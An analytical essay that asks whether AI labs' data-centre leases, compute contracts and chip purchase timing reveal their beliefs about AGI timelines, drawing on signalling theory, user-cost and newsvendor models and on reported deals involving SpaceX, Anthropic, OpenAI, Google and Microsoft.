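SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic after failing to combine it with two other campuses, more than ten miles away, for training, according to a Bloomberg account relayed in Constantin (2026), *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. SpaceX ran into delays between the campuses, the network was ageing, and the site contained several generations of Nvidia chips. The slowest chips can hold back a training run that spans mixed types, but the chips were still valuable for inference, where a customer can give each type its own requests. Anthropic planned to use the capacity mainly to serve Claude subscribers, according to The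 Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

A rough calculation shows how valuable the agreements are. They cover about 325,000 GPUs, including some at the newer Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. The GPUs would need about 440 megawatts at Colossus 1's ratio of chips to power. Building that much capacity would have cost about $18 billion at $40 billion per gigawatt, the highest building cost that Wachter and Wachter cite. The newer chips use more power, so the true cost could be higher.

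The rent is $15 billion a year before running costs, so SpaceX would recover the estimated $18 billion cost in a little over a year. But IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* explains that either side could give 90 days' notice after the first three months, so the contract guaranteed only six months' rent. That was at most $7.5 billion, or about 42% of the estimated cost, so SpaceX could have lost more than $10 billion if nobody else had wanted the machines. If the contract ran its full term to May 2029, SpaceX would collect nearly $45 billion.

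The tenant has since asked for more. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that by October the agreed price had risen to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Neither side can give notice before January 2027 on one agreement or March 2027 on the other.

Colossus 2 looks much more like a deliberate bet on training. It uses only Blackwell chips, and SpaceX was training Grok 5 there. Yet in *SpaceX*, the commentator robonomics estimates that SpaceX had leased about 205,000 of its 550,000 GPUs to Google and Anthropic after the deals of May and June. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for 110,000 of them, or about $11.50 per GPU-hour, compared with $5.30 under Anthropic's original contract. New, uniform chips are the best equipment for training and evidently also the easiest to rent out at a high price, so a company that doubts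 short timelines risks little money by buying them.

The high recovery at both sites depends on two customers that are frontier developers, Google and Anthropic. Google can fall back on its large advertising business, but Anthropic relies on sales of Claude and on investors' confidence. If either weakened, SpaceX might need a new tenant at the same time as other owners.

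## When a costly commitment shows real conviction

Chips that are easy to rent out reveal little about their buyer's beliefs, so an observer should look for commitments that would hurt a company if it were wrong about AGI. But these commitments also impress investors, which means a company may want to make one, or appear to, whatever it believes.

### Spence's model

The standard account of this problem is the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which uses education as its example. An employer cannot tell which applicants are more productive. Some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Education makes nobody more productive in the example, but each unit costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

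Reaching *y*\* raises a worker's wage by 1. It costs a less productive worker *y*\*, so that worker won't do it if *y*\* is above 1. It costs a more productive worker half as much, so that worker will do it if *y*\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, and the employer's assumption about educated workers turns out to be right.

The signal works because it costs more for people who lack the quality. If education cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. A difference in cost isn't always enough, though. If workers could buy only one or three units of education, one unit wouldn't separate the groups and nobody would want three.

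Spence also describes a stable outcome in which everyone buys education and the employer learns nothing from it. Suppose half the workers are in each group and the employer assumes that anyone without education is worth 1. Educated workers then earn the average, 1.5, so even the less productive will pay for up to half a unit of education. AI labs could end up in a similar position if investors treated the lack of a multi-gigawatt plan as an admission of doubt. Every lab would announce such a plan, and investors would learn nothing from the announcements.

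A *signal* in the everyday sense is something a company does partly because others will see it. Other decisions reveal a belief as a *by-product*, because the company would make them even if nobody were watching. A lab that quietly pays extra for generators that let a site open four months earlier probably wants the extra time. If it announces the purchase at a press event, it may also want the publicity.

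By-products are usually better evidence, since the company gains nothing from an observer's reaction. But outsiders rarely see them, and if analysts start tracking a particular by-product, managers have a reason to stage it.

### A commitment that only believers would make

Suppose a company is considering a commitment that breaks even if demand for AI reaches the level people would expect from AGI, and loses an amount *S* if demand falls short. Believers in near-term AGI put the chance of a shortfall at 20%, and doubters put it at 70%. Either way, investors who see the commitment treat the company as a believer, which is worth *B* to it.

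A believer commits if 0.2 × *S* is less than *B*, which means *S* is below 5*B*. A doubter stays out if 0.7 × *S* is more than *B*, which means *S* is above about 1.4*B*. Only believers commit when *S* is between those limits. If *B* is $10 billion, the range is about $14 billion to $50 billion. Both types would make a smaller commitment, and neither would make a larger one.

The table shows the expected gains from a $30 billion commitment when the company would not bear the whole loss. These gains include the $10 billion from convincing investors. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

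| Terms | Company's loss if demand fails | Believer's expected gain | Doubter's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company bears the whole loss | 30 | 4 | −11 |
| The company recovers 60% through other uses | 12 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| Lenders and partners bear two-thirds | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| The company can withdraw for free | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Doubters stay out only in the first row, so the size of a commitment is a poor guide to conviction. A $100 billion project on which the company could lose $10 billion is weaker evidence than a $30 billion project on which it could lose all of it.

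Lenders would charge more interest for taking on the risk, but this doesn't make the investment a reliable sign of conviction. A company that would go bankrupt if the project failed pays the interest in full only if demand holds up. Believers think that is more likely than doubters do, so they expect to pay more of the interest.

The signal can also fail when the investment is worth making anyway, and this matters more for AGI timelines. Spence points out that if education is too productive relative to its cost, everyone invests heavily and it may stop working as a signal. The equivalent for AI is a data centre that ordinary AI sales can pay for. People who expect steady scaling might put its chance of failure at 25% instead of 70%. Their expected gain from the first row would then be $2.5 billion, so they would commit too. Only a loss of between $40 billion and $50 billion would still separate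 them from believers.

### What OpenAI announced and what it signed

OpenAI's computing plans changed several times in 2025 and 2026, and the headline totals combined contracts with intentions. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (January 2025) described a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion" in American data centres over four years and would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. Fortune's *What is the Stargate AI project* (2025) described the remaining $400 billion only as "expected".

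DatacenterDynamics' *OpenAI announces The Stargate Project* reported that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had financial responsibility for the project and OpenAI had operational responsibility. Construction was already under way in Texas, probably at the Abilene site, which Oracle was leasing from the developer Crusoe. If the other $400 billion had never appeared, OpenAI would have lost some credibility but not the money itself.

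In September 2025, OpenAI and Nvidia announced plans for at least 10 gigawatts of data centres (OpenAI, 2025). They signed a letter of intent, which usually records a plan the parties have yet to turn into a contract. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as each gigawatt entered service.

The next day OpenAI and its partners presented five new Stargate sites to the press in Texas. They promised to reach the full target of $500 billion and 10 gigawatts by the end of 2025, ahead of schedule, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025). Nobody can build 10 gigawatts in three months, so the promise could only have meant lining up sites and partners. Fortune called the event a media spectacle to counter critics, which would make it a signal in the everyday sense, whatever commitments lay behind it.

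The totals kept growing. In the autumn, The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts* counted agreements for more than 20 gigawatts. The trillion came from multiplying that capacity by OpenAI executives' estimate of about $50 billion per gigawatt, so it was an estimate of construction costs, not of what OpenAI owed. At the end of October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a plan for 30 gigawatts at about $1.4 trillion (Storyboard18, *Sam Altman unveils $1.4 trillion AI expansion plan*, 2025). A week later he wrote of "commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next 8 years", which Bort (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI has $20B ARR and about $1.4 trillion*, compared with expected annualised revenue of just over $20 billion.

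Much less than $1.4 trillion was under contract at a stated price. Tunguz lists $300 billion for Oracle, at $60 billion a year from 2027 to 2031, and $38 billion for Amazon over seven years. OpenAI had also promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Those three agreements come to $588 billion, or 42% of the $1.4 trillion. Some of the rest was much less firm, such as the $90 billion Tunguz counts for AMD, another chip maker, which is potential revenue from 6 gigawatts of chips.

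In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it was aiming for about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. Futurism's *OpenAI cuts spending plan* described this as well under half the original commitment, but that commitment was $1.4 trillion over eight years, a longer period. Spread evenly, it would have come to $875 billion in the five years from 2026 to 2030, which makes the cut about 31%. The cut was smaller still if OpenAI had planned to do most of its spending later.

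The figure had risen again by July, when a presentation that OpenAI prepared for a computing deal projected about $856 billion of spending on computing power and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Stan cautions that the February figure may have covered fewer kinds of spending, and that partners finance much of the building. The February figure was a target and the July figure a projection, so neither measured what OpenAI was obliged to pay.

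The nearest thing to a count of contracts comes from AIStockWire, a little-known tracking site. Its *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (November 2026) put OpenAI's signed contracts at $730.4 billion. That total uses face value and includes agreements to spend "up to" some amount, so it is a rough upper limit on what OpenAI had agreed to pay. Most of the contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms, so nobody can work out from the total how much OpenAI would owe if it cancelled.

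The Oracle and Microsoft deals, both made in 2025, account for three-quarters of that total. They remained on the list while OpenAI's public target fell by hundreds of billions of dollars and its private projection rose again. An observer who treated each new figure as a change in OpenAI's beliefs about AGI would have revised their estimate several times while the largest known contracts stayed in place.

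### Why a company without conviction might still commit

One reason is cheaper capital. Suppose a lab needs to raise $50 billion by selling new shares. If investors value the company at $500 billion after the sale, the existing owners give up 10% of it. If more excited investors value it at $600 billion, the owners give up 8.3%. The difference is worth $10 billion at the higher valuation, which is the value of *B* in the example above.

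A lab that needed $150 billion would gain $30 billion from the same change in valuation. Doubters would then make any commitment on which they could lose less than about $43 billion, so the $30 billion commitment would no longer be evidence of conviction. Labs that depend on outside money therefore have the most to gain from looking convinced, and observers should discount their commitments more than those of a company that pays from its own profits.

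A lab also competes for researchers, who may prefer to work where they expect to have plenty of chips. Many hold shares in their employer, so they have another reason to care whether its plans impress others. Government support can matter too. OpenAI presented Stargate as a way to secure American leadership in AI and protect national security, and Fortune reported that President Trump offered to help with emergency declarations.

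A large commitment could also discourage rivals. If one lab reserves most of the power in a region, a competitor may build elsewhere or give up, which benefits the first lab even if it expects only ordinary AI sales. A signed contract deters rivals better than a press release, because after a press release they can wait to see whether the lab goes ahead. A lab that doubts AGI is near could therefore make a binding commitment, as well as a hollow one, to deter rivals.

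The audience can also start to prefer restraint. Futurism noted that investors had become uneasy about very large spending plans by the time OpenAI announced the lower target in February. The announcement may have been meant to reassure them, so it was weak evidence that OpenAI had lost faith in short timelines.

### Whether investors can see through it

Investors in AI labs can read contracts instead of relying on announcements. If they notice that a company can cancel a commitment at little cost, they will give it little credit for signing, so *B* shrinks for such commitments. A company that is really convinced then has a reason to accept firmer terms.

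Kurlat and Scheuer's *Signaling to Experts* (2017) extends Spence's model to employers who also have direct but imperfect information about workers, with some better informed than others. AI investors are in a fairly similar position. A large backer may see a lab's confidential contracts, while someone buying Oracle shares has to infer their contents from public documents.

How much the public can see varies between labs. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing shows that it owes billions for compute while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). OpenAI filed confidentially, and Altman then said that its listing would not come in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Outsiders must therefore rely on filings by OpenAI's suppliers. The numerical thresholds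 in the rules for those filings apply to a single year or a single transaction (Cape Fear Advisors 2026, *Adding It Up*), so a contract with most of its payments years away may get little attention.

Even a basic figure such as revenue can mislead investors. On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion. A few weeks earlier, a figure of about $70 billion had circulated, because investors had increased OpenAI's number to make it comparable with Anthropic's, which includes sales through cloud partners. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% on the day of the report and Oracle's fell 6%, although Cape Fear Advisors warn that the timing doesn't prove the report caused the falls.

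Even with better disclosure, contracts would show only what a company would lose in various circumstances, not how likely it thinks those circumstances are.

### A test for any announcement

A practical test is to ask who would lose what, and when, if AI kept selling well but AGI came in 2037 instead of 2029. Strong sales are part of the test because a loss that occurs only in an AI slump would deter someone who expects a slump, but not someone who expects steady scaling.

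Research on how governments make threats believable helps with the "when". Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished costs that a government pays in advance, such as the cost of moving troops, from costs that it suffers only if it backs down. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added fixed costs that fall due later and advance costs that the sender can recoup by following through. For an AI company, the four might be:

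- money already spent on preparing a site;
- embarrassment if it abandons a public promise;
- yearly payments under a contract it cannot cancel;
- a deposit that the supplier deducts from later purchases.

In Quek's experiments, deposit-like costs made a signal more believable even when they were low, while the other kinds worked only when they were high. The experiments measured what people found convincing, which may differ from what is reliable. Yearly payments need particular care because a company may be unable or unwilling to make them when they are due.

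Stargate did poorly on this test at its launch, because nobody had yet shown that anyone's money was at risk for most of the $500 billion. The Oracle contract does better, since OpenAI agreed to pay $60 billion a year until 2031. But the July presentation projected revenue of $350 billion in 2030. If OpenAI could earn that from ordinary AI, it could pay Oracle without AGI. If revenue stayed near the $36 billion it expected for 2026, OpenAI couldn't pay, and much of the loss would fall on Oracle and its lenders. The contract is therefore decent evidence that OpenAI expects very large sales, but much weaker evidence that it expects AGI by 2029.

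It would be stronger evidence if a lab used its own cash to guarantee a site that was useful only for training AGI, with a large final payment due in 2030. A lab that expected AGI to arrive by 2029 and earn money quickly would expect to make that payment easily, while a lab that expected steady scaling would expect to owe a large sum for a site it could not use to serve customers.

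## Buying computing power now or waiting for cheaper chips

A company that buys AI chips this year usually gets less computing power for its money than one that buys next year. A company that expects AGI in 2028 may accept that, while one that expects it in 2037 seems to have more reason to wait. Whether the second company should wait depends on how much it could earn from the chips in the meantime.

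### Finishing sooner by starting later

Five researchers at the University of Arizona's observatory worked out the basic trade-off in 1999. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, imagined a researcher with a fixed budget and one very large calculation. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, a common form of Moore's law. If the job would take *N* months on today's machine and the researcher waits *s* months before buying one, the job finishes after

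*s* + *N* × 2^(−*s*/18) months

A calculation that would take 41.2 months if started now finishes about three months sooner if the researcher waits a year and buys a better machine. The calculation then takes only 26 months, for a total of 38 months including the wait.

Computing power per dollar grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.72, every 26 months. Waiting therefore never helps with a job that takes less than 26 months on today's machine. For a longer job, a researcher should wait until new machines could finish it in 26 months, then start.

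A computer bought now may soon be outdated. *Computational Asteroseismology* describes a parallel computer that astronomers built for their own work. Soon after they finished it, new processors were four times as fast as the ones they had used. But waiting only helps if chips keep improving, and *Simulations* (2012) describes Moore's law as only an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

### A fixed budget and a deadline

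A lab that expects AGI in a particular year has a deadline instead of a fixed amount of work. Suppose it has one sum to spend and wants as much computation as possible by year *T*. If performance per dollar grows at a continuous rate *g* and the lab buys at time *t*, then

computation done by *T* is proportional to *e*^(*gt*) × (*T* − *t*)

The first factor is how much faster the chips are than today's, and the second is how long they run. Waiting raises the first at a proportional rate of *g* and cuts the second at a proportional rate of 1/(*T* − *t*). These rates are equal when *T* − *t* = 1/*g*, so the lab should buy 1/*g* years before it expects AGI, or immediately if AGI is closer than that. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) derives the same result for the length of a single training run.

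Epoch AI estimates that hardware performance per dollar grows by 35% a year, which makes *g* about 0.30 and 1/*g* about 3.3 years. The table's unit of computation is one year of work by the chips the budget would buy today.

| AGI expected in | Buy now | Wait one year | Buy 3.3 years before AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.0 | 1.35 | Too late |
| 10 years | 10.0 | 12.2 | 24.6 |

A lab that expects AGI in two years would lose a third of its computation by waiting a year to buy chips. A lab that expects AGI in ten years would get about two and a half times as much computation by waiting nearly seven years.

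The formula assumes that chips keep running until *T*. If AGI is ten years away, chips bought today would have to last about twice as long as companies assume in their accounts. If they failed after six years, buying now would yield 6 instead of 10, which strengthens the case for waiting. Steady failures have a smaller effect. If about a tenth of the surviving chips failed each year, the best time to buy would be 2.9 years before AGI.

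Labs also raise new money over time. Sevilla and colleagues show that a lab with a growing budget should spend what it has 1/*g* years before the deadline and then spend new money as it arrives. A research lab that expects AGI within three years shouldn't hold cash it could spend on chips.

A harder problem is that the formula values an hour of computation equally whenever it happens. Early experiments show which later ones are worth running, which is a reason to buy sooner, but software also improves, so an hour bought later achieves more. Epoch AI estimates algorithmic progress at about threefold a year. Accounting for this progress shortens the best length for a training run from 3.3 years to 8.6 months if the run has to keep the software it started with.

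A chip owner can install new software on old chips, so the effect on purchases is milder. If software improves threefold each year, the same calculation puts the best purchase date about 1.4 years before AGI. A lab that expected AGI in two years would then wait about seven months before buying. But labs need chips to develop that software, so the calculation probably overstates the case for waiting.

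### How quickly new chips improve

The 3.3-year figure also depends on what the lab needs from a chip. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%) for the chips that companies bought from 2023 to 2025. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) measured calculation speed separately from memory, going back to the mid-2000s.

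| What a dollar buys | Growth per year | Best time to buy before AGI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware performance, Epoch AI's trend estimate | 35% | 3.3 years | Epoch AI |
| Performance of AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | 49% | 2.5 years | Epoch AI |
| FP16 speed, Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 41% | 2.9 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| FP32 speed, Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 31% | 3.7 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
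| Memory capacity, same GPUs | 9% | 11.6 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Memory bandwidth, same GPUs | 8% | 13.3 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |

In the first four rows, the boundary is roughly three years, close to the line between the two expectations. Small differences near the boundary hardly matter. With 49% growth, a lab that expected AGI in exactly three years would gain less than 2% by waiting for the ideal date.

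The memory rows lead to a very different conclusion. Bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data from its memory, often limits how fast the chip can run a large model. A lab whose work is mostly limited by memory bandwidth should buy now even if it expects AGI in ten years, because it gains so little by waiting.

Progress is also much less smooth than the formula assumes. Epoch AI found growth of only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, followed by roughly a doubling each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. A buyer therefore usually has to decide whether to wait for a particular chip. If it arrives in *w* years and is *m* times better per dollar, waiting yields more computation when

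*T* > *m* × *w* / (*m* − 1)

If a chip twice as good is a year away, the threshold for waiting is two years. Even a lab that expects AGI in three years should wait, since it would get four units of computation by then instead of three. Waiting for one big improvement is therefore weaker evidence of long timelines than the smooth formula implies. Nvidia plans to release new products every year (NVIDIA, *Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025), so there is nearly always another chip to wait for.

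Buyers largely ignored this logic in 2024. By Epoch AI's estimates, they spent about $23 billion on H100s and H200s in the third quarter, and the GB200, with about 1.9 times the performance per dollar, went on sale in the fourth. If buyers could get GB200s within six months, only those who expected AGI within about a year should not have waited. Yet MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* records that customers were speeding up their purchases of the older generation while preparing for Blackwell. They probably didn't all expect AGI by late 2025. More likely, they needed chips for work that would pay in the meantime, or couldn't count on getting Blackwell in time.

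### When a year's rent is worth more than the discount

A company with customers loses revenue while it waits. Economists call the cost of holding an asset for a year its *user cost*. For a chip,

user cost = price × (interest + wear + yearly fall in the price of equal computing power)

The company should buy now if a year's rent minus running costs exceeds the user cost. A lab that uses its own chips can count as rent either what it avoids paying or what another company would pay to rent them.

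A company should buy a chip now if the chip will earn more this year than it costs to own this year. The expected date of AGI doesn't enter this comparison, which the company can repeat next year. Two companies with opposite beliefs about AGI should therefore make the same choice if they face the same rents and expect the same chip prices. Their beliefs might still affect the prices they expect. A company that expects a rush for chips before AGI may think prices will rise, which would give it a further reason to buy early.

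Recent figures allow a rough test. According to Akash Network, a marketplace for rented computing power, Morgan Stanley put the price of a GB300 rack at about $3.99 million. With 72 GPUs to a rack, that is about $55,000 each, including a share of the other equipment. The calculation below uses three assumptions:

- Interest is 15%, the return that Wachter and Wachter require.
- Wear is 10%.
- Equal computing power gets 33% cheaper in a year, which is what 49% growth in performance per dollar implies.

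The user cost is then 58% of the price, or about $32,000 a year, which is $3.67 for every hour of the year. Akash Network's median on-demand rent for the closely related B300 was $7.98 an hour in August 2026. To cover the user cost, an owner would need to keep about 46% of the listed rent after discounts, idle hours and running costs. Even if the price of equal computing power halved within the year, the owner would need only 59%.

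Rents have also risen since. Nebius, a cloud company, raised its B300 rate from $7.85 to $9.50 an hour, effective 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Customers with multi-year contracts pay less than the listed prices, but the margin is wide enough to allow large discounts.

The test was much closer in 2025. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 that year at $26,000, which gives a user cost of $1.72 an hour on the same assumptions. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) reports that one rental index fell from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. At the June price, an owner would have needed to keep 73% of the rent to cover the chip, and more to cover the rest of the server, which the $26,000 excludes.

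SemiAnalysis says that before late 2025, most people in the industry expected H100 rental prices to fall considerably as the newer Blackwell chips spread. Buying H100s for research in mid-2025 would therefore have been modest evidence of urgency, but few companies did so. Epoch AI estimates that spending on H100s and H200s fell from $8.7 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $0.6 billion in the fourth, while buyers moved to Blackwell.

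Rents then recovered in 2026, although the size of the rise depends on the index. World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* cited Silicon Data, a price tracker, which put the H100 at just under $2 an hour in January and nearly $3 by August. The B200 rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cited another tracker, Ornn, which recorded larger gains from January to October, of 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200.

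Ornn's figures may partly reflect volatile spot prices. *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks* (Tunguz, 2026) reported that the B200's spot price rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks that spring. An owner can't rely on a price that changes so quickly, but both trackers show rents rising, and waiting for cheaper chips would make sense only if rents mattered less.

Sevilla and colleagues considered a strategy for labs that rent chips. If hourly prices keep falling, a lab should wait until shortly before its deadline and then rent a huge number of chips for a short time. A lab that had followed this strategy from January 2026 would have faced higher prices and a shortage.

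Owners of finished data centres who wait for cheaper chips also bear the cost of an empty building. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* that a gigawatt site costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which $15 billion to $17 billion is land, power and the building's shell. At 15% a year, leaving a $16 billion shell empty for a year costs $2.4 billion. If the remaining $39 billion of equipment became a third cheaper in that year, waiting would save about $13 billion. The empty building alone is therefore a poor reason to buy early, and the lost rent is a much better one.

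Buying chips now is evidence about a company's AGI timelines only if the company would give up little income by waiting. This could happen if it has no product and is unwilling to rent its chips out, or if it is buying in a slump. In 2026, rental income alone could justify an early purchase, so the purchase is very weak evidence of when the company expects AGI.

### Looking for a lab that waited

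Declining to buy could be more revealing. If a lab could afford and obtain current chips but left its researchers short of computing power until the next generation arrived, it would be acting as though it had time to spare.

A lab's decision to wait for the next generation of chips is weaker evidence that it doubts near-term AGI if those chips will be much better, because more labs that expect AGI soon would also wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of believers in near-term AGI and 30% of doubters would wait. An observer who initially saw a 30% chance that a lab was a believer would lower it to 7% after seeing the lab wait. If the new chips were so good that 25% of believers would wait, and the share of doubters stayed at 30%, the observer would lower it only to 26%.

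The closest public case involving a frontier lab is OpenAI's decision in early 2026 not to expand its Stargate site in Abilene. OpenAI and Oracle had been discussing an expansion from 1.2 to about 2 gigawatts since mid-2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*, the technology news outlet The Information reported that power for the expansion was about a year away and that Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, would be available by then. UDN's *OpenAI為何放棄德州資料中心擴建？*, citing the same report, adds that OpenAI wanted to put Rubin chips in new data centres rather than mix two generations at one site.

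Rubin could be worth waiting for. Tom's Hardware reports that it has five times Blackwell's inference performance, and Morgan Stanley estimates that a Rubin rack costs $7.8 million, about twice the price of a GB300 rack. If the racks hold equal numbers of GPUs, performance per dollar would rise about 2.6-fold. If Rubin were a year away, a lab without customers should then wait for it unless the lab expected AGI within about 1.6 years. The performance figure is for inference, though, and research workloads may gain less.

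But OpenAI gave up little or no computing time at Abilene, because Blackwell chips couldn't have run there without power either. It also kept its wider 4.5-gigawatt agreement with Oracle. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* quotes Sachin Katti, who runs OpenAI's computing expansion, as saying the company chose to put the extra capacity in other locations. There were other possible reasons too. The Business Times' *Oracle and OpenAI end plans to expand flagship data centre* blamed financing and OpenAI's frequently changing demand forecasts, and reported that Meta was considering the site. None of this shows that OpenAI postponed its research because it expected AGI to be far off.

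Microsoft comes closer to saying it prefers to wait. In eWeek's *Satya Nadella Debates the Future of Microsoft (and AI)*, Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, suggested that a "big pause" in Microsoft's expansion had let Oracle catch up. Nadella replied that Microsoft had wanted to avoid becoming a low-margin host for one company and getting stuck with old hardware. In *Satya Nadella* (2025), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a company should be "scaling in time as opposed to scale once and then be stuck with it". He explained that future racks would need very different power and cooling.

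The pause fits Nadella's views on diffusion, since he thought that changes comparable to the Industrial Revolution might take 20 or 25 years instead of 70 to 150. But it mainly involved capacity for a customer, OpenAI, and his concern about low margins would justify it whatever he thought about AGI. In the same interview, Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said that the company tried to increase its training capacity tenfold every 18 to 24 months, which suggests that it was not content to let its research wait.

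Supply queues make it hard to tell whether a lab is choosing to wait for cheaper chips, because a lab that receives no new chips for a year may have wanted them badly but ordered too late. In its results call for the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia said that cloud providers were sold out and that even its older chips were fully in use (Rev's *NVIDIA Q3 2026 Earnings Conference Call* has the transcript). SemiAnalysis found that by spring 2026 customers had booked all the rental capacity due to come online until August or September.

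A patient lab may also order early to keep its place in the queue or avoid a price rise. Akash Network cites a report that Nvidia systems shipping from early 2027 would cost around 17% more. If the queue is one year long and chips improve by 35% a year, even a research lab that expects AGI in just over four years should order now, because the chips would arrive close to its best purchase date. An observer therefore needs to know when the lab ordered, when it could have taken delivery, and how much it ordered ahead.

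## How much capacity to order ahead, and on what terms

A lab that wants a lot of computing power in 2028 generally has to reserve it in 2026 or 2027, before it knows what its customers will pay. Anthropic has not reserved as much as suppliers would sell it, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks something beyond AGI will probably arrive within three years.

### Patel's question and Amodei's answer

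In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei gave roughly even odds that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within one to three years. He meant AI that can match Nobel Prize winners intellectually and use a computer as people do, which is a higher bar than the usual definition of AGI.

Patel pointed out that the market for such a system would be worth trillions of dollars, so a company that believed in it should want the largest data centre it could get. Yet Amodei had recently stressed that Anthropic bought compute more responsibly than its competitors. Patel thought that caution would be rational for someone with more moderate timelines.

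Amodei replied that he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure how soon revenue would follow. Trillions in revenue might arrive one or two years after genius-level AI, or even five, though he doubted it would take that long. Data centres take a year or two to reserve and build, so Anthropic had to decide in early 2026 how much compute it would have in 2027.

He gave the example of Anthropic, whose annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026, after growing roughly tenfold a year. If that continued, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Anthropic could prepare by ordering $1 trillion of compute a year for five years. But if revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save the company. It would also go bankrupt if the growth came a year late, or was fivefold a year instead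 of tenfold.

Amodei's conclusion about the $800 billion case is harsher than his own figures justify. Later in the interview he described a simplified lab that earns $150 billion in revenue and spends $100 billion on compute, half of it for research. At that ratio, a company expecting $1 trillion of revenue would buy about $667 billion of compute, which it could probably still pay for if it earned $800 billion. His other two cases are much better supported. Revenue at the end of 2027 would be $250 billion with fivefold growth or $100 billion with a year's delay, and either would ruin a company that owed $667 billion a year.

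Patel thought a lab could use the compute even if customers were slow to buy, because its AI geniuses could start their own companies or do AI research. Amodei asked whether spending $1 trillion a year on compute would achieve much more than spending $300 billion, and Patel answered that it would if a competitor was spending $1 trillion. Amodei accepted that there would be some gain, but thought the risk of bankruptcy outweighed it.

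He also argued that the industry as a whole was already building what Patel's view required. He estimated that it would add 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and roughly triple that every year, reaching about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, this would cost several trillion dollars a year.

Patel eventually agreed that the caution made sense, but only because he thought the geniuses were a long way off. Amodei's position seemed to him compatible with expecting to wait ten years for AI to generate trillions of dollars. Amodei said he did not expect to wait that long. In the slowest case he found plausible, the geniuses would arrive in 2028, when revenue was in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue would reach the trillions by 2030.

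Amodei's statement is good evidence of what he believes, if he is sincere. But Patel's point was about Amodei's orders, and it could be correct even if Amodei is sincere. A model of ordering under uncertainty helps to show whether Patel is right.

### Ordering before demand is known

Economists call this the newsvendor problem. A newspaper seller buys copies in the morning without knowing how many people will want one, and unsold copies are worthless by evening.

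Suppose a unit of capacity costs *c* and brings in *p* if a customer uses it. The seller should keep adding units as long as *p* times the chance of selling the next one exceeds *c*. The best order is therefore the one at which

chance that the order covers all demand = (*p* − *c*) / *p*

The right-hand side is the gross margin. In Amodei's stylised figures, $50 billion of compute serving customers supports $150 billion of revenue, so the margin is two-thirds. The lab should therefore order up to the 67th percentile of demand, which would give it enough capacity in two out of three possible futures.

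How much capacity to order depends heavily on which costs count. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.3 billion in revenue, a margin of 85%. Including training and research, its compute bill was nearly $9 billion. If every extra customer requires a matching increase in research, the margin is 45%, and Anthropic should order up to the 45th percentile of forecast demand instead of the 85th.

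Unsold capacity may also be worth something. If the lab values an unsold unit at *s*, the denominator becomes *p* − *s*. If a unit costs $1, brings in $3 when sold and is worth 50 cents unsold, the lab should order up to the 80th percentile. Patel's argument that the geniuses could do research amounts to a higher *s*, which is a good reason to order more.

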